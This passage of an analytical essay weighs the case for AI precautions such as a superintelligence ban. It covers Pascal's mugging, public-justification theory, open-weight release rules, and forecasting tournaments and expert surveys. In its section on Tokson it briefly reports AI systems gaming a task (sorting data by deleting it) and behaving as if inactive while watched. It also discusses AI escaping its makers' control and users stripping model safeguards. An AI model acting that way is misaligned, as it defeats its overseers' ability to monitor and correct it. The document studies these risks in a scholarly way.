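They accept that verdict but doubt that it settles the case of AI, because nobody can be sure that later disasters will happen whatever people do. But the village example suggests a weakness in their argument. A climber who falls and tries again starts from the ground, whereas AI developers don't start from nothing after an accident, and their next system will probably be more powerful than the one that failed. An early failure prevents a later and worse one only if it persuades people to stop or change course. If it doesn't, withholding safety measures just adds a smaller disaster to the larger one.

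Still, safety work may well make companies confident enough to build more powerful systems, so it could plausibly lead to a catastrophe. This possibility counts against safety research more than against a ban, since a ban would aim to stop companies from building those systems. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on some kinds of AI research among the policies their argument might support.

### The reply that the danger is likely

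People who want strong AI precautions often reply that the comparison with Pascal's mugging is mistaken because the probabilities they have in mind are not tiny. Irving's estimate is about 50%, and Alexander's is between one in five and one in three. Homeowners buy insurance against far less likely events, and nobody considers that a case of Pascal's mugging.

Anyone who shares those estimates is right to dismiss the comparison. But they are estimates of P(C), and they are high only because Irving and Alexander think H, or something close to it, is fairly likely, so telling Pinker that the danger is 20% amounts to telling him he is wrong about H.

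Advocates can't answer this objection by pointing out that catastrophe would be very likely if H were true, because Pascal's mugging has the same structure. If the mugger really has magical powers and keeps promises, the reward is almost certain. The offer is bad because nobody has any reason to think the mugger has such powers. To show that their case is different, they have to give reasons for believing H, the premise their opponents dispute.

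Even a doubter who puts H at one in a thousand cannot call the argument Pascalian, so its advocates need less agreement than it may seem. This doubter may reject a ban because it costs too much, but not because the probability is too small to consider. A high estimate of the danger, however, doesn't justify every claim that advocates make. If they say that AI risk should outweigh all other concerns because trillions of people might live in the future, their argument also depends on humanity surviving every other danger long enough for those people to exist, which is less likely the greater those dangers are.

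### When one catastrophe deserves more weight than its opposite

Anyone can answer a story about a catastrophe with a story about the opposite one. If there is no evidence for either, they cancel out, as the two muggers do. A claim deserves more weight than its opposite if people have independent reasons to believe each step from the action to the disaster, and if observations match what they would expect if the claim were true but not what they would expect if it were false. Climate science meets these conditions much better than Manson's story about emissions cuts. The depression of the 1930s did help bring militarists to power, so his story has some basis, but it depends on several such steps in a row.

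In the debate over AI, both sides have better support than an appeal to invented gods. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a mechanism for catastrophe, though they have no precedent for it. Opponents of a ban can point to the Iraq war of 2003, which the United States and its allies started over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. That war shows that enforcing disarmament can lead to war, but not that it would lead to war between nuclear powers.

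If we ignore the ban's cost and keep the earlier figures for q and e, the ban removes a 22.5% chance of catastrophe for the believer, who puts p at 0.5, and a chance of about one in 2,200 for the doubter, who puts p at 0.001. If a nuclear war would be as bad as extinction, the doubter should oppose the ban if it raises the chance of such a war by more than one in 2,200. If the war would be only a tenth as bad, the doubter's limit rises to about one in 220, and the believer should support the ban even if it were certain to start the war.

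## Whether governments may act on premises that citizens dispute

A precaution can be the right choice for everyone who believes H and still be something that a government may not force on people who don't. Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, gives the example of a conscript called Anthony. His country is fighting a just war, but only its top politicians and diplomats know why it is just, and they keep the reasons secret. Anthony looks hard for evidence that the war is justified and finds none. Forcing him to fight is troubling even though the war is right. (Brinkmann himself denies that citizens must always be able to tell whether a use of power is legitimate.)

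People who doubt H are better placed than Anthony, because Yudkowsky and Soares have published their reasons. But a ban would still make doubters give something up for a claim they have examined and think false. The break-even rule can be used to work out what the believer and the doubter should each want, but not whether either may impose that choice on the other.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

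The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments may not restrict AI on the strength of a disputed danger. The argument in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that limits people's freedom must be able to explain to them why.
2. "Controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject" are not a good enough explanation.
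3. The need for an explanation grows with the cost of the policy, and grows further if the cost falls unevenly.
4. Restrictions on AI development are costly, and nobody can explain the probabilities behind them in a way that should convince a sceptic.
5. Governments should therefore reject such restrictions.

The fourth step depends on their view that forecasts of AI catastrophe are guesses, based on neither comparable past cases nor an accepted theory. The principle still allows governments to act against some unprecedented disasters. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists can estimate the chance that one will from thousands of small impacts and some physics, and a government could explain that estimate to anyone.

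Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. They discuss at length why forecasters might exaggerate the danger but set aside why forecasters might understate it, since only the high estimates are being used to limit anyone's freedom. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. One reader objected that if the danger is so hard to estimate, they can't be confident that restrictions would increase it. The objection is fair, but their argument doesn't depend on that claim, because if the burden of proof is on those who want the restriction, its opponents don't have to show that it would backfire.

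Narayanan and Kapoor have since made their own forecast. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its largest effects to take decades, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic measures. They also think measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal. Anyone who accepts this has a further reason to oppose a ban. But Irving and Alexander, who are also reasonable people, don't accept it. A government that left AI companies alone because it expected AI to be normal would therefore also be acting on a controversial belief. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that leaving people alone needs no justification, so the dispute depends largely on whether inaction should be exempt in this way.

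### Tokson's reply

The law professor Matthew Tokson objects in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that the principle would invalidate a large share of existing law and prevent most new regulation. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetically modified organisms when they could only estimate or guess at the risks. He admits that AI is more uncertain than any of these.

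Political philosophers call a similar problem the empty set objection. If anyone with a decent reason can defeat a law, hardly any laws are left. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, the most prominent answer is Gerald Gaus's, which compares a proposed rule with having no rule at all, instead of with each person's favourite rule. Drivers who think a speed limit is too low would still rather have it than no traffic law. This comparison justifies most criminal, property and traffic law, but not a ban on superintelligence, because people who reject H would rather have no ban. Tokson is right about the principle as Narayanan and Kapoor word it, but a more careful version would allow most ordinary law and still block the ban.

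Tokson also argues from maximin, which he takes to favour regulating a technology that might cause a catastrophe of unknown probability. This doesn't help much against doubters like Pinker, who deny that the threat is credible enough for maximin to apply. Tokson doesn't apply the rule strictly, since he allows that regulation could be wrong if the benefits it prevents would probably outweigh the harms. He is also defending something much less burdensome than a ban. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, and which the governor vetoed later that month. Narayanan and Kapoor's own third step implies that a less burdensome rule needs less justification.

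### Public justification in Rawls, Quong and Gaus

Narayanan and Kapoor call their principle a core principle of liberal democracy, and philosophers have worked out several versions of it. Under public justification, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains it, a government may enforce a coercive law only if every member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. This standard falls between requiring everyone's actual consent, which would let any one person block a law, and requiring only that the law be correct, which would let whoever was right impose it on everyone else. Defenders usually ground the standard in respect. On this view, a government that coerces people for reasons they could not reasonably accept is treating them as mere objects of force.

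John Rawls applied the requirement of justification only to the basic structure of government, basic rights, and the distribution of important resources such as income. On other matters, citizens may vote according to their whole view of the world. The justification must be addressed to reasonable people and draw on shared political values and widely accepted facts, including uncontroversial scientific conclusions. Rawls counted people as reasonable if they offer one another fair terms and accept what he called the burdens of judgment, which are the ordinary causes of honest disagreement, such as complex evidence and differences in experience.

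Rawls limits the requirement of public reason to matters that affect basic rights or the distribution of important resources. In *The Scope of Public Reason* (2004), the philosopher Jonathan Quong finds no good reason for this limit and considers a broader view, on which the requirement covers every coercive political decision wherever possible. Narayanan and Kapoor need something like the broader view, because under Rawls's version they would first have to show that a restriction on AI affects such matters. It may, and critics doubt that anyone can separate these matters from ordinary legislation.

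Gaus differs from both on who must have a reason and whether those reasons must be the same. He considers real people as they would think after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning, and lets them support a law on different grounds. The *Public Justification* entry compares this to trade. A person with apples and a person with bananas can both have reason to swap, without sharing a reason or even knowing each other's. A limit on the size of AI systems might likewise win the support of one citizen who believes H, another who fears that a few companies will become too powerful, and a third who fears for her job. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues for a coalition of this kind between people worried about present harms to human rights and people worried about future catastrophe, because both want public oversight.

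But if supporters may use their own reasons, so may opponents. Pinker could reject the limit for reasons nobody else shares, provided he would still hold them after a respectable amount of reasoning.

Philosophers who want a common basis for laws also disagree about what people must share. The strictest standard requires everyone to share the reason itself, while a looser one, accessibility, requires them to share only the standards for judging it. *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism’s Accessibility Requirement* uses scientific reasons to show that the strict standard excludes too much. The argument for H is probably accessible, since Pinker and Alexander dispute it with the same kinds of evidence. Accessibility is enough to admit H to the debate, but it doesn't give Pinker sufficient reason to endorse a ban.

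### Whether the requirement covers disputes of fact

Most of this theory grew out of disagreements about religion and morality, and some philosophers would not extend it to facts. *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification* (Bellolio 2025) sets out their two main reasons. The first is that factual beliefs matter less to people. Harry Brighouse argued in 1998 that revising moral beliefs, unlike revising empirical ones, may require people to revise their sense of who they are. The second is that factual disputes are easy to settle, because everyone can ask the experts.

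Bellolio answers the first by pointing out that beliefs about climate change have become badges of political identity in the United States. He adds that a policy depends on facts as much as on values. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a government deciding whether to close schools needed both knowledge of how the virus spread and a view about how to weigh the lives of the old against the education of the young. So if citizens are entitled to a justification of one, they seem entitled to a justification of the other.

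Bellolio answers the second reason by denying that citizens recognise the same experts. Catriona McKinnon holds that people who deny human-caused warming are outside the limits of reasonable disagreement. Bellolio prefers Neil Levy's view that people on both sides defer to those they trust, and that those who trust the right people are luckier, not better at reasoning. He thinks governments owe a justification to people who reject established science, but he doesn't conclude that governments must give in to them. He leaves open what sort of justification would be good enough.

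If Bellolio is right, nearly everyone's factual doubts count, and Tokson's worry about existing law gets worse. Narayanan and Kapoor could avoid much of this problem by accepting McKinnon's view. Climate laws would then pass the test because their factual basis is established science, while a ban on superintelligence would fail because no scientific consensus makes it unreasonable to doubt H, or to believe it. But governments could then act only after the science had settled, and precautionary principles exist because that may be too late.

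### Affirmers and Deniers

The most systematic treatment is the philosopher Klemens Kappel's *Fact-dependent policy disagreements and political legitimacy* (2017). He imagines a country divided into Affirmers, who firmly believe some factual claim, and Deniers, who firmly reject it. The two groups have the same values and would agree on a policy if they agreed about the fact. They have argued for years and shared their evidence, and each has a theory of why the other is mistaken. The dispute over AI is fairly similar, since the optimists and pessimists whom Koçak and colleagues studied differed mainly in their forecasts and causal claims.

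A legitimate policy, for Kappel, is one that people can accept even while they think it mistaken. That sets several requirements. Being legitimate must differ from being correct, at least one option has to qualify, and both sides must be able to tell which one it is. The things that make a policy legitimate must also make it more likely to be correct, and people must have some moral reason to comply. Kappel tests eight things that might make a policy legitimate, and finds that each can fail:

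| Possible source of legitimacy | How it can fail |
| --- | --- |
| The truth about the disputed fact | Each side thinks it already has the truth |
| What fully rational people would believe | Each side thinks its own belief is the rational one |
| What people could reasonably believe | Both beliefs may be reasonable, so no single policy follows |
| The highest-ranked policy that both sides can agree on | If there are two options and the sides rank them in opposite orders, there isn't one |
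| Only the facts that both sides accept | The disputed fact drops out, so the policy may be disastrous |
| A majority vote on the facts | The majority may be misinformed, and the losers will think it is |
| The judgement of experts | The sides disagree about who the experts are |
| The judgement of elected politicians | They may rely on badly supported claims |

Kappel suggests that legitimacy may be one merit of a policy among others rather than a requirement. If every policy had to be legitimate and none was, no policy would be permissible, which he calls absurd. Where no option is legitimate, a government would have to decide on other grounds, such as expected utility, rights or fairness. So if nobody can justify H to Pinker, that counts against a ban but does not rule it out.

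### A weaker premise that doubters may accept

Advocates of precaution often say that H doesn't have to be likely, because even a 1% chance of extinction is too high. Bengio similarly thinks people who disagree about the probabilities can generally agree that extinction deserves special attention, if only to make sure that its probability is infinitesimal.

The slogan claims both that the chance is at least 1% and that 1% is too high to accept, given what the precaution costs. People can accept the first claim and reject the second. If P(C given H) is 0.9 and a precaution halves the danger, a 1% chance that H is true makes the precaution worth 0.45% of L. That would justify a lot of research and testing, but not the ban in the earlier examples, which costs 1% of L. A government can therefore use a shared minimum probability to work out how much to spend on precautions.

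The budget is limited to what the precaution is worth to the citizen who gives H the lowest probability. For the doubter who puts H at one in a thousand, that is 0.045% of L, and for Pinker it may be close to nothing. Gaus's standard might raise the limit a little, because a respectable amount of reasoning should include some allowance for one's own mistakes. In an earlier example, such an allowance raised one man's estimate from one in a million to about 0.5%, which would make the precaution worth about 0.23% of L to him. But a government can only use an allowance that the citizen would accept on reflection, because using a larger one would again impose its own view on him.

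Believers in H can also object that a policy built on the lowest estimate isn't neutral. If H is true, a programme of research and testing might leave most of the danger in place. Kappel makes this objection to using only the facts that both sides accept. In disputes about catastrophe, that restriction always favours whoever expects less danger.

### The risk that inaction imposes

Many liberals presume in favour of freedom. In Stanley Benn's version, anyone who interferes with someone else must justify doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to assume that the government is interfering. Someone who believes the argument for catastrophe would say that the AI companies are, since they expose everyone to a danger that hardly anyone has agreed to. Bengio compares these companies, which profit from a risk that everyone bears, to fossil fuel companies and to the makers of thalidomide, a drug that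 caused severe birth defects.

Whether the companies are endangering anyone depends on H, but a doubter who gives H even a small probability concedes that they impose some risk. If H has a probability of one in a thousand and would lead to catastrophe nine times out of ten, building superintelligence gives every person alive a chance of about one in 1,100 of being killed. At $10 million a life, that is a cost of $9,000 per person. Few regulators would let a chemical plant impose such a risk on its neighbours without their agreement. A doubter with these figures can still oppose the ban because it costs too much, but can't say that the companies' work is no one else's concern. Pinker could say that, because he finds most of the scenarios preposterous.

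Consent can't decide the matter alone, because nobody has consented to the ban's effects either, including the deaths of people whom a safe superintelligence might have cured. Societies also don't normally require everyone's consent to a risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, and most people accept this because they also travel by car and the same rules bind everyone. AI fits that pattern less well because a handful of companies create the danger, though a safe superintelligence could benefit everyone.

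One could instead compare the strength of each person's complaint, judged by that person's own beliefs. Someone who assigns H a probability of 0.5 believes they have a 45% chance of being killed under a policy of inaction, and few doubters expect to lose that much from a ban unless they share Bostrom's hopes of a thousand-year life. But this method gives the most weight to the most extreme beliefs. A man who was certain that vaccines were deadly would have an overwhelming complaint against a vaccination programme. The method works only if someone first decides which beliefs are reasonable enough to count.

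Kappel doubts that governments can usually choose inaction. A government that relaxed its controls on genetically modified crops would be replacing one set of coercive rules with another. AI companies likewise depend on the state to enforce their contracts and to keep protesters out of their data centres. This dependence weakens the claim that the state needs no justification for leaving them alone. Still, protecting a company's property is a smaller intervention than closing the company, so some presumption against the ban remains.

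### Votes and experts

When shared reasons don't settle which policy to adopt, people can still agree on a way to decide. The *Public Reason* entry distinguishes two cases. If several policies can each be justified to everyone, a vote between them is unobjectionable as long as people can accept voting as the method. If shared reasons give no answer, some philosophers recommend postponing the decision, finding a mutual accommodation or even drawing lots rather than letting one side act on reasons the other rejects. But postponing a decision on the AI ban lets development continue, which is what believers object to.

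A vote can also be a way of finding the truth. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a large group of independent voters who are each slightly more likely than not to be right will usually reach the right answer. If 1,001 people each have a 51% chance of being right, the majority is right about 74% of the time, but this falls to about 26% if each has a 49% chance. Kappel points out that a side that loses the vote will suspect that the voters were each more likely to be wrong than right. Voters also tend to rely on the same sources, so they aren't independent.

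He sees more promise in letting elected politicians choose which facts to rely on, since voters know their views and can remove them. He thinks this means giving up the idea that the right policy depends on the truth. That seems too strong, because people who lose an election can accept that a law binds them while still believing it rests on a mistake and trying to repeal it. The possibility of repeal means that elections justify a ban better than they justify inaction, since a later parliament can repeal a mistaken ban but not reverse an extinction. A treaty would be harder to undo than a national law. Elections also leave out most of the people at risk, because one country's decision to let a company proceed endangers people everywhere who can't vote there.

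Experts could settle the matter if both sides recognised the same ones. Tokson relies on a survey in which a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more, and Bengio cites one in which the median was 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather trust specialists in forecasting, whose estimates are much lower, though they have only limited trust in them too. The two sides disagree about whom to ask as well as about the answer. Kappel allows that delegation works where the sides recognise the same experts, which is more likely for narrow questions. People who disagree about H might well accept the same laboratory's finding on whether a particular model helps novices grow a dangerous virus.

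### A rule on releasing models openly

Narayanan and Kapoor give limits on open AI models as an example of a restriction whose heavy burdens fall unevenly. A developer releases a model openly by publishing its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can run and alter it. Suppose a government proposes to ban the open release of every model above a certain level of capability. The ban would hurt researchers, small firms and users who rely on free models. Companies that keep their models private would lose nothing and might gain customers.

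Someone who believes H could defend the rule on the grounds that developers can't reliably control the goals of advanced AI and can't recall a model once it's published, since anyone can copy it, train it further and remove its restraints. Bengio disputes the argument that good systems would defeat bad ones if everyone had powerful AI, because a well-meaning owner may still have a badly behaved system, and an attacker with a biological weapon may have an advantage that no number of defenders could overcome. If H is true, a single release could be fatal, so a believer would apply the rule to all capable models until somebody solves the problem of control. A developer who rejects H would have to give up publishing because of a belief he considers false. Even if H is true, the rule is incomplete, since a hostile system would be dangerous inside a private company too.

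The second defence leaves H out. Both sides can accept that nobody can withdraw or repair a published model, that users can remove its safeguards, and that some people would use it to cause mass harm if they could. Most people would also agree with Bengio that nobody should publish the genetic sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. Both sides can also accept that open models have benefits, such as allowing university researchers to study them.

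These premises support a narrower rule. Before publishing a capable model, a developer would have it tested to see whether it gives substantial help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks, beyond what people can already get elsewhere. The developer could publish the model unless it gives such help. Suppose the testers conclude that a release would add a one in 10,000 chance of an epidemic as costly to the United States as Covid-19. At the earlier estimate of $16 trillion, the expected loss is $1.6 billion. Anyone who accepts the testers' figure and thinks the release is worth less than $1.6 billion has a reason to support withholding it, whatever they think of H.

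The government could also make the burden more even. It could require private models to pass the same tests before companies sell access to them, and give trusted researchers controlled access to the models it keeps from publication, as Bengio proposes. Developers might still dispute a test's results, but they could repeat the test, and their dispute would concern an existing model.

Someone who believes H will find the narrower rule too weak, because it would allow the release of a model that is no help to terrorists but has goals of its own that the tests didn't cover. To stop that release, the government would have to either find evidence about the model's goals that doubters could accept or overrule the doubters.

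## Forecasts and expert surveys of AI catastrophe

People who disagree about how likely H is might still agree to use someone else's estimate. Forecasters and AI researchers have published many estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and advocates of strong precautions often cite them. If even the most sceptical experts put that chance high enough to justify a given precaution, their estimate could serve as a shared premise.

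### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 people to estimate the dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The participants were specialists in those subjects and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages over four months, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. On the long-run questions, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction.

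*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the spread of their estimates that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| | A quarter were at or below | Median | A quarter were at or above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

If all the danger comes from H, a ban that halves the danger is worth 1.5% of L at the AI experts' median and 0.19% at the superforecasters'. The ban in the earlier examples costs 1% of L, so it is justified only at the experts' median. Cheaper measures, such as safety research, are justified at both. At $10 million a life, halving a 0.38% danger is worth $19,000 per person, far more than anyone proposes to spend on such research. But a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero, so even 0.38% is not a minimum that everyone accepts.

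Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite four months of argument and incentives to persuade.

Waiting won't show who was right unless extinction happens. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that humanity's survival to 2100 would hardly favour a forecast of a 0.4% chance of extinction over one of 3%. Survival is only about 1.03 times as probable under the lower forecast as under the higher one (0.996/0.97, a ratio known as the Bayes factor). Someone who began by thinking the two forecasts equally credible would end up giving 50.7% to the lower and 49.3% to the higher.

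### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The tournament also asked about events in the near future, and by mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
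| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results would favour the experts by a factor of about 65 if they were independent, but faster progress in language models explains all of them, so the true factor is much smaller. Still, anyone who relied on the superforecasters because they expected AI to develop slowly now has less reason to rely on them.

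That correction concerns whether anyone will build superintelligence and has little bearing on H. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving by 2100 and catastrophe a 1.9% chance if it did. If its arrival were certain, the overall figure would rise only to 1.9%, still below the experts' median. To close the rest of the gap, the superforecaster would have to change their mind about what such a system would do.

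Hydrogen made with renewable electricity, however, cost more than forecast. The price was $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

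According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants with accurate short-run forecasts were about as worried about the long run as the others, so a government can't use these scores to decide whose view of extinction to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred the superforecasters because earlier research had found trained forecasters more accurate than specialists, but the tournament's results don't support that preference.

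Several newer surveys ask for predictions that people can check within a few years. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looks back at AI Digest's survey on one year of AI progress. The fifth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring AI panel, published in February 2026, asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on a forecasting benchmark. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complains that the institute's summary left out nuances in the full report. These surveys can build up a record of who predicts AI capabilities well, but that record provides as little evidence about H as the Olympiad result did.

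### Looking for the cruxes

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a smaller, more intensive study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in the spring of 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so neither figure represents a wider population.

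The aim was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI, which no single result is likely to settle. Sceptics must also consider any event that would greatly raise their estimate unlikely, because a person's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. If a sceptic at 0.12% would move to 5% after some event, they can give that event at most a 2.4% chance, since 2.4% of 5% is 0.12%. Sceptics therefore don't expect to see the evidence that would change their minds, and if they are right, the two groups will still be far apart in ten years.

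The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues, which first appeared in December 2025 and which they revised in September 2026, reached a similar diagnosis without bringing anyone together. They had language models compare 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and pick out the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the others were settled. They then compared each type's share of the roots with its share of all the premises:

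| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgements | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Forecasts stand out most, since they cause disagreement more than twice as often as their number would suggest. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people. Ten optimists answered that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Others answered that because people design AI, it lacks the drives that would make it dangerous. Koçak and colleagues describe the dispute as one of design versus emergence, between people who see AI as an artefact its makers can control and people who see it as a process that escapes their control.

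That is close to a dispute about H itself. Anyone who thinks engineers choose the goals of the systems they build will reject Yudkowsky and Soares's starting point, and the median forecast across people who accept it and people who reject it mostly reflects how many of each were surveyed.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Tournaments involve few people, so advocates often turn to surveys. The best known is Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The treaty draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites its finding that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

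Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. This range probably explains why Tokson could refer to a majority of experts while the treaty draft gives 38%. The median was 5% among people asked whether AI advances would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 10% among people asked whether a failure to control AI would do so. Losing control is only one way AI could lead to that outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Respondents apparently found the outcome easier to imagine when the question named a cause.

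Forecasts of timing also depended on how the question was worded. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance of machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks. Forecasts that shift by decades with the wording can hardly be used to judge whether the probability of a danger is above or below a break-even point of 2.2%.

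About 15% of those contacted responded. The share of everyone contacted who would give a figure of 10% or more could therefore range from about 6%, if none of the nonrespondents would, to about 91%, if all of them would. Both extremes are implausible, but the survey can't establish where between them the true share lies. It does show that thousands of people who know the field have not dismissed the danger, so Pinker's word "preposterous" seems too strong. Someone who thinks AI researchers tend to exaggerate the power of their technology will still not accept their median as a premise.

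### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think better surveys would not help, because forecasters have no past cases to estimate from. Insurers can predict car accidents because they have such a set of cases, called a reference class. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research introduced superforecasters, has argued that even apparently unique events belong to reference classes. People asking in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro could look at failed negotiations, countries that had left international agreements, or forced currency conversions.

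Forecasters have tried to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe by comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that none of these comparisons shows whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

A good theory could replace past cases as a basis for forecasts, as physics partly does for asteroids. The closest equivalent in AI is a family of models that estimate how much computation the human brain performs and assume that an equally capable machine would need about as much. Narayanan and Kapoor call these assumptions tenuous and add that the models don't address loss of control.

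The remaining reason to trust an extinction forecast is the forecaster's record, but a good record on one subject may not carry over to another. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this, because skill at predicting elections has no bearing on aliens. They suspect that estimates of AI extinction reflect beliefs people held before they started forecasting. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

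They also think the scoring rules bias forecasts upward. A forecaster who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 10%, 0.1% or 0.001% will expect the best score from reporting the average, about 3.4%, rather than the middle value, 0.1%. They think the middle value may be closer to what people ordinarily mean by a belief. But the average is the right figure for an expected-value decision about precautions.

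The argument is strongest against treating 3% or 0.38% as a measurement. It is a weaker reason to ignore the danger, because the lack of a reference class discredits low estimates as much as high ones, unless only advocates of restrictions have to justify their estimates.

### Tokson's component estimates

Tokson replies that the catastrophe as a whole has no precedent but its parts do. One can estimate how likely researchers are to build AI that surpasses people, how likely they are to fail to align it, and how likely such an AI is to destroy humanity, and then multiply the three probabilities. For the first, he cites the rapid growth in AI capabilities and machines that already outperform people in narrow tasks in games and aerial combat. For the second, he cites a program that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it, another that behaved as if inactive while researchers were watching,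 and companies and other organisations whose conduct departs from what their owners want. For the third, he notes that other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since people came to dominate the planet.

Tokson is right that forecasters can do more than guess at a single number. Events since 2024 have made the first component much easier to defend, but the other two have problems. His examples of misaligned systems support the mild version of H, but a program that deletes a list is weak evidence for the severe version. The comparison with other species is also ambiguous, because people have exterminated many species and live alongside far more.

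A pessimist could look at the precedents and choose 90%, 50% and 30%, which multiply to 13.5%. A sceptic could accept the same 90% but choose 5% for severe misalignment and 5% for the last step, and get about 0.2%. The precedents don't rule out either result. The exercise does show that the two disagree only about the last two estimates, so they can work on those questions, which are narrower than whether AI will kill everyone.

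### How many questions it takes to expose an overestimate

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a record of past forecasts can't show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They compare a forecaster who always reports the true probability of an event with one who does the same but never goes below 1%, and so reports a one in a million risk as one in a hundred. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first forecaster would need about 100 million questions to have a 95% chance of scoring higher than the second.

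Their calculation uses the log score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Call the true probability t and the floor c, here 0.01. The two forecasters differ only when t is below c, and the better one's expected advantage on such a question is

t × ln(t/c) + (1 − t) × ln((1 − t)/(1 − c)).

Averaged over all values of t between 0 and c, this is about c/4, or 0.0025. Only one question in a hundred falls in that range, so the average advantage over all questions is c²/4, or 0.000025.

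This tiny advantage has to show through the luck in the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor give each forecaster a separate set of questions, so one may simply get harder ones. On each question the log score has a variance of about 1/4, which makes the variance of the gap between two averages 1/2 divided by the number of questions, N. For a 95% chance of coming out ahead, the advantage must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of that gap:

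N = 1.645² × (1/2) / (c²/4)² ≈ 2 billion.

The published figure of 100 million is 1/c⁴, an order of magnitude that leaves out the constants.

A tournament would normally give both people the same questions. Their scores are then identical whenever t is above c, and the luck on those questions cancels out. What remains is the difference on the rare events, which has a variance of about c²/4 per question, the same number as the average advantage. So

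N = 1.645² × (c²/4) / (c²/4)² = 1.645² × 4/c² ≈ 108,000.

If the organisers ask only about events rarer than 1%, the average advantage and the variance are both about c/4, and

N = 1.645² × 4/c ≈ 1,100.

The Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, gives a similar result. Narayanan and Kapoor put the number of questions at about a trillion, but with shared questions the number falls to about 80,000.

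A thousand questions is a lot, though a well-funded tournament could ask them. The estimate is rough, because only about five of the thousand events would happen. Real forecasters also make other mistakes that don't cancel out, and events that tend to happen together provide less evidence than independent ones. Even so, it is possible to detect a habit of exaggerating small risks. The objection about aliens still holds, because being accurate about a thousand rare floods, coups and dam failures doesn't show any skill at judging what a superintelligence would want.

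### Four ways to survive

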